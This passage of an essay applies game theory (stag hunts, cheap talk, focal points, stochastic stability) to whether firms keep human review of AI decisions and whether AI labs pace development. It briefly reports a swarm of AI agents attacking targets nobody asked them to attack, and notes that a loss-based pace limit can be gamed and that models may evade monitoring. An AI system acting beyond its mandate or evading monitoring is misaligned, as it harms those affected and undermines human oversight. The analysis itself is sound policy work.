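The student experiments are a better guide to how a change in payoffs will affect firms than to how many firms will restrain. People restrained more when p* was lower, both in the eight older experiments and in the new one, despite differences in payment and procedure. A regulator who lowers p* should therefore expect more restraint, at least among firms with some experience of the game. But restraint at a given p* varied so much between groups that a regulator can't use these experiments to work out how large a fine to set. At a p* of 80%, the share who restrained by the eighth round ranged from 13% to 71%, depending on the game.

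Unlike the students, firms know their rivals, deal with them repeatedly and can spend months on a decision, which might help them reach the better equilibrium. But they also have more to lose by restraining alone. A student who did so in the Brown experiment lost at most $17.50 compared with racing, and only if the computer picked that game for payment. A company could lose its market, and its managers could lose their jobs. Firms also have to estimate the payoffs, which the students saw exactly.

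The choices of prompted models are weak evidence about how human managers behave, because they change with labels and wording even when the payoffs stay the same. They are more directly relevant if firms let AI systems decide how much review to keep, or set competitive strategy more generally. The two firms might then use copies of the same model, as in *GT-HarmBench*, or different models. When the researchers paired different models, cooperation was 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

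*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less cooperative as an open question. The experiments with people and with models don't answer it either, because the players in both make their own moves rather than delegating them. A firm that delegates chooses a model and writes its instructions, and its rival may see neither.

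## Can promises and focal points bring about restraint?

Unlike the players in those experiments, firms and governments can talk before they choose. They can also take cues from things outside the payoffs, such as a custom or a round number. Neither changes T, R, P or S, so the racing equilibrium remains, but either might make each side more confident that the other will show restraint.

### Options that stand out

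In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails. They knew they would win only if a partner they could not talk to named the same side. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. The payoffs were the same for both sides, but heads comes first in the phrase, and people expected others to notice this too. Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning one that everyone expects everyone to pick because it stands out.

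Focal points are unlikely to settle whether competitors show restraint or race, because both outcomes stand out. Both sides prefer joint restraint, but racing is the safe choice and often what everyone is already doing. Focal points are more likely to settle which form of restraint competitors adopt, once both sides want restraint.

Focal points work poorly when the options are not equally good for everyone. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich had pairs choose between the labels X and Y without talking, and paid them only if they matched. When a match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, enough for 64% of random pairs to match. When a match on X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and a match on Y paid the reverse, the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from coin tosses, because most players chose the label that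 favoured their partner. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the label that favoured themselves, and the rate was still below 50%.

Competitors will rarely find two rules equally good. If the two accounting firms wanted to require human approval for some kinds of change, a rule about payroll software would cost more for the firm that sells more of it. Unlike Crawford and colleagues' players, firms can discuss their differences, so they should do better than 38%. But they probably can't count on agreeing on a rule just because it is conspicuous.

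### Why a racer would promise restraint

The obvious remedy is for each firm to promise the other restraint. Economists call such promises cheap talk when they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argues that they may also convey no information. His example is a stag hunt with T = 8, R = 9, P = 7 and S = 0, in which a player must be more than 87.5% sure that the other will restrain before restraint has the higher expected payoff. Whatever a player does, it gets more if the other restrains, so it has a reason to promise restraint even if it does not intend to restrain.

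The standard example with a fine of 1.2 has the same feature. The table gives firm A's payoffs.

| | If B restrains | If B races | A's gain from B's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A intends to restrain** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **A intends to race** | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3 |

Even if A intends to race, persuading B to restrain is worth 3 to A. B knows this, so A's promise gives B no reason to change its estimate. If B was 60% sure before the promise that A would restrain, it should still be 60% sure afterwards, which is below the 80% B needs in order to restrain too.

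The argument applies whenever T exceeds P. A flat fine lowers both by the same amount and a bonus for joint restraint changes neither, so the difference between T and P stays at 3 whatever the size of the fine or bonus. T also exceeds P in the development models from LessWrong, RAND and Tan, because a side that races is better off when the other side doesn't.

A penalty that falls only on a lone racer can make promises of restraint informative if it is large enough. With a penalty of 3.5, the payoff from racing alone (T) falls to 1.5, while the payoff when both firms race (P) stays at 2. A firm that intends to race then wants its rival to race too, because that spares it the penalty. Only a firm that intends to restrain gains by persuading its rival to restrain, so its promise is informative. Liability for negligence could have this effect where courts judge firms by industry custom. Both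 firms racing would still be an equilibrium, but each would have a reason to believe the other's promise.

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's argument but suspect that talking would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. They distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once others believed it. Under the fine of 1.2, a promise to restrain is not self-signalling, but it is self-committing, because if B believes A and restrains, A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3.8 by breaking it.

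A would therefore break its promise only if it doubted that B believed the promise. This makes talk more useful than Aumann's argument suggests, but the reasoning is still circular, because A keeps its promise if it expects B to trust it, and B trusts A if it expects A to keep its promise. It is also an equilibrium for each firm to ignore everything the other says and race.

### Experiments with talk

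In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues used a stag hunt in which the safe action always paid 800 points. The risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. The critical belief is 80%, the same as under the fine of 1.2. Over the second half of the rounds, the share of pairs in which both took the risk was

- 0% when nobody could send a message
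- 53% when one player could announce an intended action
- 91% when both could.

One-way announcements may have worked less well because the sender heard nothing from the receiver. In the last group, the players each announced an action, without conversation or negotiation, and neither had to keep to it.

But T equals P in this game, so a player who intended to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other. The result therefore does not test Aumann's argument.

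In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Charness tested whether messages help when the sender always prefers the other player to take the risk. When senders announced an action before choosing one, most pairs reached the better outcome, as Farrell and Rabin expected. When senders chose first and announced afterwards, messages helped much less, although the payoffs were the same and the receiver could not see the sender's choice in advance in either version. Aumann assumes the sender has already decided what to do, while Farrell and Rabin assume the sender is still deciding and can be influenced by its own promise. A pledge to keep human review may therefore be more convincing before a firm has planned its budget around dismissing the reviewers.

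Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, which compared a game like Cooper and colleagues' with one in which T was higher than P. Hardly any pairs reached the better outcome in either game without messages. When both players could send messages, about 70% of pairs reached it in the first game but only about 20% in the second.

The accounting firms under a fine are playing the second kind of game. These experiments suggest that exchanging promises would help them somewhat, but much less than you would expect from Cooper and colleagues' 91%. If a regulator can influence T and P separately, reducing a racer's gain from its rival's restraint should make promises more effective.

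### "I would pause if everyone paused"

In 2026, leaders of AI companies have made many such statements about the development race. Fudenberg and Koh recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

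Taken at face value, both men were saying that R exceeds T for their companies, which would make the race a stag hunt if their rivals feel the same. But a company that planned to race would also benefit if its rivals believed this about it. Such statements are informative only if companies that plan to race are less likely to make them, perhaps because they expect to be embarrassed when someone takes up the offer.

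The difference need not be large. Suppose two firms face the payoffs under the fine of 1.2, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is a committed racer. Joint restraint can be an equilibrium only if that chance is at most 20%. If every firm would say it favours a joint pause, hearing the other firm say so leaves the chance at 30%. If only half of committed racers would say so, but all other firms would, the chance falls to about 18%, and joint restraint becomes an equilibrium.

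Amodei has since qualified his position. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives two main reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and AI has great benefits. The first reason would no longer apply if everyone paused, as the question in Davos assumed, but the second still would. A rival that took his January answer as a commitment to join any universal pause should now be less sure that he would join one.

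### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies have written a similar condition into their safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards the companies will apply as their models become more capable.

- **OpenAI:** In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the other developer.
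- **Google DeepMind:** In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, the company says that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.
- **Anthropic:** In the 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In the version of February 2026, it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

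Such a clause is a warning to any rival thinking of racing alone that the advantage may not last. But like the threat in a trigger strategy, it gives nobody a reason to leave a joint race. It is also less reassuring to a rival worried about being left behind, because it lets the company relax its safeguards based on its own reading of what others are doing, which may be wrong.

A committed racer could also publish such a clause and invoke it later, so publishing one reveals little about a company's intentions. OpenAI's promise to announce any change is more useful, because rivals can observe the announcement. A binding contract that took effect only if all the others signed would be a stronger commitment, but these clauses are statements of policy that each company can rewrite.

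Anthropic justified its 2025 clause by saying that once another company had created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. This reasoning makes sense if one reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, as in most models of the development race. It applies poorly to delegation, where each firm's unreviewed decisions usually add to the harm.

### From a pause to a pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and pace limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

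Fudenberg and Koh write that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on September 29. The commitments are voluntary and, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

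Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for other companies, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. This should reassure rivals more than a statement of support would, because a company planning to race in secret would have more to fear from having outsiders on site. It also gives other companies a way to check later promises.

The calls for pacing lacked an obvious place to stop. Schelling observed that wartime enemies can agree on "no gas" much more easily than on "some gas", because "some" raises questions of how much, where and when. A complete halt is similarly simple. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training, and once companies have rejected a halt, they need another line they will all recognise.

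### A limit on perplexity

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that nobody had answered how to measure the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist offered an answer on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Better predictors have lower perplexity, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

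Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want shared rules so that cautious laboratories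 don't fall behind. They also say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls their post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a common scale is useful even before anyone marks a limit on it. But a scale is not enough to create a focal point, because loss falls smoothly as models improve and no value stands out as "no gas" does in war. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to a natural line, but two laboratories could easily disagree about whether a model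 has crossed it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss curve and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the details.

Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

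A company could also easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as strong. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

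The two companies both want a shared line but disagree about what it should measure. Kaplan's set of measures describes a model's capability better, but it is a worse focal point because four scales offer many more places to draw a line than one does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts perplexity as a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a reaction that perplexity is at least better than counting computing power, since much recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently.

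Crawford and colleagues' experiment suggests that small differences in who benefits could also keep companies from agreeing on a limit. A limit on loss is harder on a company whose strength is pretraining, while a limit on final capability is harder on one that gains more from reinforcement learning. Each company could sincerely prefer the measure that restricts it less. Unlike the players in the experiment, the companies can negotiate, and Kaplan's offer to collaborate is a good sign, but they could still fail to agree.

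The ease of cheating is probably the most damaging of Kaplan's objections. An imperfect line can still coordinate behaviour as long as everyone can see when someone has crossed it. If a racer can make its loss look worse without giving anything up, it can pass for a company showing restraint, and its rivals have less reason to restrain themselves in return. Outside evaluators with access to the training process might detect this, so Amodei's first step could make OpenAI's metric more usable. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, but OpenAI's published figures are for loss on its internal code, which its competitors don't have.

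### Talking to competitors

Competition law limits how far the companies can settle this among themselves. A court could treat an agreement to slow AI development like an agreement to restrict output, since customers may get less for their money when rivals agree to hold back their products. Amodei says that some helpful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The legal concern has substance, because companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have a similar worry about government intervention, which could mainly protect the incumbents.

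Pachocki's proposal may be easier to reconcile with the law, because Kaplan describes it as something each laboratory could do by adopting its own limits. Separate announcements might still break the law if the companies had negotiated them beforehand. But players in Cooper and colleagues' experiment reached the better outcome 91% of the time by exchanging simple announcements, without any negotiation. If two companies only need to reassure each other, public statements may do much of what private talks would, though they would do less to settle a disagreement about what the limits should be.

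### A line for delegation

All of these proposals limit how capable AI systems become. A company could respect any of them and still let its existing systems make decisions without human review. A limit on delegation would have to specify which decisions need a person's approval.

The closest equivalent to "no gas" is a rule that AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. The rule is easy to state and covers a single class of decisions, so there are no matters of degree to negotiate. However, it is a weak test of whether cheap talk works, because each state may want to keep human approval whatever the other does. Promises matter more for ordinary military strikes, which are much harder to define and where waiting for a person could cause a state to lose the battle.

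European data protection law has a civilian equivalent in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Because the article defines this class of decisions by their effects on people, the definition does not become outdated each time a model improves. The word "solely" is difficult, since a company might add a person who approves whatever the system recommends.

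Anthropic has recently limited one kind of delegation in its own research. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes the wait as experimental and reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

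A number of days is easier to understand than a value of loss, and evaluators inside a company could check the wait against records of when a model finished training and when researchers began using it. But 14 days is no more natural a stopping place than 60 or 90. The rule also only postpones delegation, and once the 14 days have passed, it would not by itself require anyone to approve the model's work.

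A workable line for the two accounting firms might be that a named employee approves every AI-written change to code that moves customers' money. A rule covering every such change is easier to recognise than one covering "most risky changes". It also builds on existing practice, since businesses already require signatures for large payments and a firm that stopped requiring them would stand out. Routine edits are a poor place for the line because Anthropic's coding agent now makes them without asking by default.

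The firms would still have to agree on what counts as approval. Otherwise, either could rush its reviewers and still technically keep its promise. A promise would be harder to evade if it specified the class of decisions, the minimum review time and the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. But it would also be a weaker focal point, since the firms would have to negotiate each of those numbers, and the firm with more payment software would bear more of the cost.

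## What changes with more competitors and more time?

The calculations so far mostly involve two players, but accounting software has many suppliers, and each can reconsider its review policy every quarter. The results on group size depend only on payoffs, so they apply to both delegation and development. Theories of gradual change assume that players revise their choices many times. This assumption fits delegation better than development, because one laboratory might win a development race for good.

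### When one racer is enough

Suppose there are several firms, and each one that races is fined 1.5. A firm that restrains gets 4 if all its rivals restrain and 0 if any of them races. A firm that races gets 3.5 if all its rivals restrain and 0.5 otherwise. The critical belief (p*) is 50%, as with two firms, but it now refers to the chance that every rival restrains.

In a market of five firms, if each of a firm's four rivals independently restrains with probability q, the chance that all four restrain is q⁴. This exceeds 50% only if q is above 84%.

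Assuming that rivals choose independently may be too pessimistic, because firms read the same news and buy from the same insurers. If all four rivals made the same choice, 50% confidence that they would restrain would still be enough. A firm with no idea what its rivals will do could treat every number of restraining rivals, from none to four, as equally likely. In a global game, a firm whose estimate is exactly on the boundary has this belief, because its estimate is equally likely to hold any rank among the five firms' estimates. The chance that all four rivals restrain is then 20%. The firm should therefore restrain only if p* is below 20%, which requires a fine above 1.8.

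| Number of firms | Confidence needed in each independent rival (p* = 50%) | If every number is equally likely, p* must be below | Fine needed for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 71% | 33% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 84% | 20% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 93% | 10% | 1.9 |

A fine above 2 removes the racing equilibrium however many firms there are. With many firms, the fine needed just to make restraint a good bet is therefore almost as large as the fine needed to rule out joint racing.

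Restraint is much easier if it pays once a critical mass of rivals restrains. The next table uses the same payoffs and again has five firms, but varies how many of a firm's four rivals have to restrain for restraint to pay.

| Rivals that must restrain | Confidence needed in each independent rival (p* = 50%) | If every number is equally likely, p* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 84% | 20% |
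| At least 3 | 61% | 40% |
| At least 2 | 39% | 60% |
| At least 1 | 16% | 80% |

Software is probably close to the top row, because a firm that drops review can serve almost any number of extra customers. A racer that needs staff or factories to grow can take only some of its rivals' business, so the others may still be able to exercise restraint. A government can also lower the threshold, for example by opening a contract to compliant suppliers once three of the five comply, rather than all five.

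### Large groups and growing groups

Experiments confirm that group size matters when the result depends on the weakest member. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) brought into the laboratory a game in which each player picks an effort from 1 to 7. Each player's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with their own effort. Any common effort level is an equilibrium, and everyone earns the most when all choose 7.

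Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* uses a version in which a player who chooses 7 earns $0.90 if everyone else does too, but loses $0.30 if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 1 always earns $0.30, so p* is 50% for a choice between 7 and 1. A player in a pair therefore needs 50% confidence that the other will choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 who thinks the others act independently needs about 95% confidence in each of them.

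In all seven of the original groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third. Fixed pairs reached 7 in 12 of 14 cases. Weber combines these results with later experiments to show the lowest effort in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
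| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Yet large groups outside the laboratory often coordinate. Weber suspected that this is because they start small, and tested the idea with groups of 12 students. Five groups played at full size from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 in all of them. In nine other groups, two students played alone for several rounds, and the rest then joined, almost always one at a time, after watching the group's results. Five of these nine groups kept a lowest effort of at least 3 for two or more rounds at full size, and three of those five reached 7.

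Newcomers had to know the group's history. In three further groups that grew at a similar pace, the newcomers had not seen earlier results, and the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time there were eight players. Growing too fast also seems to lower effort. In a related experiment by Weber, four students acted as managers and decided when to add people. All four expanded too quickly, and effort dropped. Two of them started again, grew more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest efforts were 6 and 7.

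For the accounting firms, this suggests that two or three suppliers should establish a record of restraint before inviting others to join. But Weber's students earned a fixed amount while they waited and could not hurt the pair already playing, whereas firms outside an agreement can keep racing and take its members' customers. Gradual growth is more promising where the early members gain from restraint whatever outsiders do, as in a payment network that admits only firms with human review. Weber also points out that the experiment does not show how to fix a large group that has already settled on low effort.

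### The share that tips a market

Suppose 12 firms compete for contracts, each time against one randomly chosen rival. A firm's average payoff then depends on the share of its rivals that restrain, so one firm racing no longer removes the benefit of restraint for all the others. Each firm occasionally reviews its policy and picks the action with the highest payoff against the current mix of rivals, without predicting how that mix will change. Economists call this best-response adjustment.

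A firm does best to restrain when the share of its rivals that restrain is above p*, because that share is also the chance that the next rival restrains. The critical belief p* is therefore also the market's tipping point. With a fine of 1.2, p* is 80%, so each firm restrains if at least nine of its 11 rivals do. If fewer do, firms that reconsider will drop review, which gives the next ones more reason to do the same.

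The outcome then depends on what firms have done before. If all 12 firms have been racing and a regulator raises the fine from 1.2 to 1.7, p* falls to 30%, but the share of restrainers is still zero. Each firm's best response is therefore to keep racing, as it is at any fine below 2.

### Counting mistakes

Firms do not always choose the best response. A new manager might bring back reviewers on principle, or a firm might drop them as an experiment. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, asked which outcome prevails in the long run if players occasionally make such mistakes. An outcome is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time in it as mistakes become ever rarer. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys the work that followed.

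The stable outcome depends on how many firms must make a mistake at about the same time to move the market from each equilibrium to the other. With the fine of 1.2, if all 12 firms race, nine must restrain by mistake before any of the others wants to join them. If all 12 restrain, three racing by mistake can be enough to move the market to racing, because each remaining restrainer then sees only eight of its 11 rivals restraining.

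| Fine | p* | Mistakes that can end joint racing | Mistakes that can end joint restraint | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80% | 9 | 3 | Racing |
| 1.5 | 50% | 6 | 6 | Both |
| 1.7 | 30% | 4 | 8 | Restraint |

If each firm makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, at least three will do so in the same round about once in 5,000 rounds, and at least nine about once in 5 quadrillion. The market can therefore leave joint restraint far more easily than it can return to it, and this imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer. With two actions and enough players, the long-run outcome is always the risk-dominant one, even though none of these firms chooses by assuming even odds on what the others will do. Young reached the same conclusion for players who see only a sample of recent choices, which is closer to the position of firms that know only some of their rivals' policies.

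An obvious objection to the long-run prediction is that it can take too long to come true. Suppose the fine is 1.7 and all 12 firms are racing. Restraint should eventually win, but only after at least four firms make a mistake in the same quarter. If each firm has a 1% chance of a mistake every quarter, this happens about once in 50,000 years, and the wait grows rapidly with the number of firms. Within any period that matters to a regulator, firms in a market like this will almost certainly keep racing.

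### Neighbours

The wait can be much shorter if each firm competes with only a few others. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) compares populations in which players meet only a few neighbours with large populations in which anyone can meet anyone. In the large populations, history largely determines what people do.

If the 12 firms are arranged in a circle, each competes only with its two neighbours. A payroll supplier, for example, might compete with a tax software firm on one side and an invoicing software firm on the other. At a fine of 1.7, a firm restrains if one of its two neighbours does, since 50% is above the p* of 30%. Once two adjacent firms restrain, neither wants to change, and restraint can spread around the whole circle. One firm restraining by mistake can start this if a neighbour responds before that firm returns to racing. If each firm has a 1%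 chance of a mistake each quarter, some firm will make one about every two years, and more often in a larger circle.

Racing spreads in the same way when it is risk dominant. At a fine of 1.2, a firm drops its reviewers as soon as one neighbour does, so one mistake can spread racing around the whole circle. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment with a three-player game in which people in fixed groups quickly reached the equilibrium that was better for everyone, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. Local competition therefore makes it more important that p* is below 50%.

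### Where mistakes come from

Counting mistakes works only if they are about equally likely whether players are racing or restraining. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question this assumption with a stag hunt in which T = 4, R = 8, P = 6 and S = 0, so p* is 60%. With equal mistake rates, racing prevails, because 60% of a large population must err to leave it and only 40% must err to leave restraint. But when all players restrain, they earn the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to experiment, while players who all race might try restraint in the hope of earning more.

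Suppose the mistake rate is ε when most players race and ε to the power a when most restrain. In a large population, restraint prevails if a is above 1.5. For example, racers might try restraint 1% of the time while restrainers try racing less than 0.1% of the time. If mistakes become rarer, the ratio between the two rates must grow for this result to hold. Bergin and Lipman prove that, with suitably chosen small mistake rates, any equilibrium that could last without mistakes can become the long-run outcome.

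The game theorist Roger Myerson argued that mistakes with large losses should be much rarer than mistakes with small ones. In the 12-firm market with a fine of 1.2, this would favour racing, because a firm that restrains by mistake while all the others race loses 0.8, but one that races by mistake while all the others restrain loses only 0.2. Both accounts of mistakes are plausible for firms, so stochastic stability cannot predict where a market will end up without evidence about why firms deviate.

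The outcome also changes if firms copy successful rivals instead of working out a best response. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) shows that when players meet in random pairs and adopt the action that has recently earned more on average, the equilibrium that is better for everyone prevails, even if it is not risk dominant.

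Weidenholzer explains why with a simpler rule, in which everyone copies the single most successful player. Suppose the fine is 1.2, and two of 12 racing firms restrain by mistake and happen to meet. Each gets 4 while every other firm gets 0.8, so the others copy them. Two mistakes can therefore establish restraint, compared with nine under best-response adjustment. To undo joint restraint, at least six of the 12 firms must race, because otherwise two restrainers would still meet.

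This depends on the two restrainers competing with each other and not with the other ten firms. If every firm competes with every other in each round, the two restrainers lose most of their contests and no other firm copies them. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million simulations of cases between these extremes, with 20 to 60 players who copied the most successful player they could see. Players were less likely to coordinate fully on the better equilibrium when they interacted more often or had more neighbours, and more likely to do so when they could see the results of more distant players.

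Firms that sell similar software usually compete with most of their rivals at once, so copying the most profitable firm will probably spread racing. Copying could help where pairs of firms work closely together, such as a bank and its software supplier, especially if they publish how well they did with human review.

### Getting out of a joint race

A regulator can try to move all the firms together instead of waiting for mistakes. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether better incentives can rescue groups that have settled on a bad outcome. Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, describes the experiment in detail. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played employees of a company, in fixed groups of four. Each chose an effort E of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

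200 − 5E + B × (the lowest effort in the group)

where B is a bonus rate. Raising effort from 0 to 10 costs an employee 50 and brings in 10B if the other three do the same, so p* is 5/B. The bonus rate was 6 for the first ten rounds, which makes p* 83%. An employee who thinks the others act independently then needs 94% confidence in each of them. As the researchers intended, most groups fell to zero effort.

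In the next ten rounds, the bonus rate rose to 8, 10 or 14, depending on the group. At a rate of 14, p* is 36% and the confidence needed in each colleague is 71%. Zero effort was still an equilibrium at all three rates, yet each increase raised effort, and a large increase raised it no more than a small one. The change itself seems to have mattered more than its size, perhaps because it gave everyone a reason to try again at the same time.

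Whether a group escaped depended on how many members responded strongly at once. The table covers the 38 groups that were at zero when the bonus went up. A strong responder is a member who raised their effort by at least 20 in the first round after the bonus increase.

| Strong responders | Groups | Average lowest effort ten rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 28.9 |
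| 4 | 5 | 30.0 |

When the bonus rate returned to 6, average effort dropped sharply but stayed above its original level, and four of the ten groups kept the whole improvement. In groups where effort fell, one member's cut in effort usually led others to cut theirs.

This suggests that best-response adjustment understates the chance that firms will stop racing once they all race. It predicts that no fine below 2 will make them stop, but people in this experiment left a similar bad equilibrium while it was still an equilibrium. A higher fine that starts on a well-publicised date might therefore persuade several firms to restore review together, and they might keep it even if the fine is later cut.

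However, each group had only four members, and they could see everyone's effort. Brandts reports that turnarounds were much rarer when employees could see only the lowest effort. A firm that brings back its reviewers in private cannot lead its rivals by example, so it would have to let an auditor confirm the change.

### What a long race does to the payoffs

In all these models, the payoffs stay the same however long people play, but delegation can change them. The longer a firm races, the more it loses the skills it would need to restore human review. Unlike Hila's lock-in, which depends on how many others delegate, this effect depends on the firm's own past.

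Lost skills mainly hurt a firm that restores review while its rivals race. It must rely on slow, inexperienced reviewers just when its rivals are taking its customers, so S falls. If all firms restore review together, they are equally slow at first and can pass more of the cost on to customers. But they may still bear some of it, in which case R falls too.

Suppose the fine is 1.5, so p* starts at 50%, and lost skills reduce the payoff from restraint by an amount s that grows as the race goes on.

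| Loss from lost skills (s) | p* if only S falls | p* if S and R both fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 71% | None (prisoner's dilemma) |

If only S falls, the game remains a stag hunt, but players need more and more confidence in each other's restraint before restraining themselves. If both payoffs fall by s, the required confidence p* is 2 − f + s, where f is the fine. The fine must exceed 1 + s to create a restraint equilibrium and 2 + s to remove the racing equilibrium, so a fine that works at the start can be too small a few years later.

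More competitors make the change more damaging. When p* rises from 50% to 80%, it takes nine mistakes instead of six to end joint racing among the 12 firms. In the market of five firms where one racer spoils restraint for all, each firm needs to be 95% confident in every rival's restraint, up from 84%.

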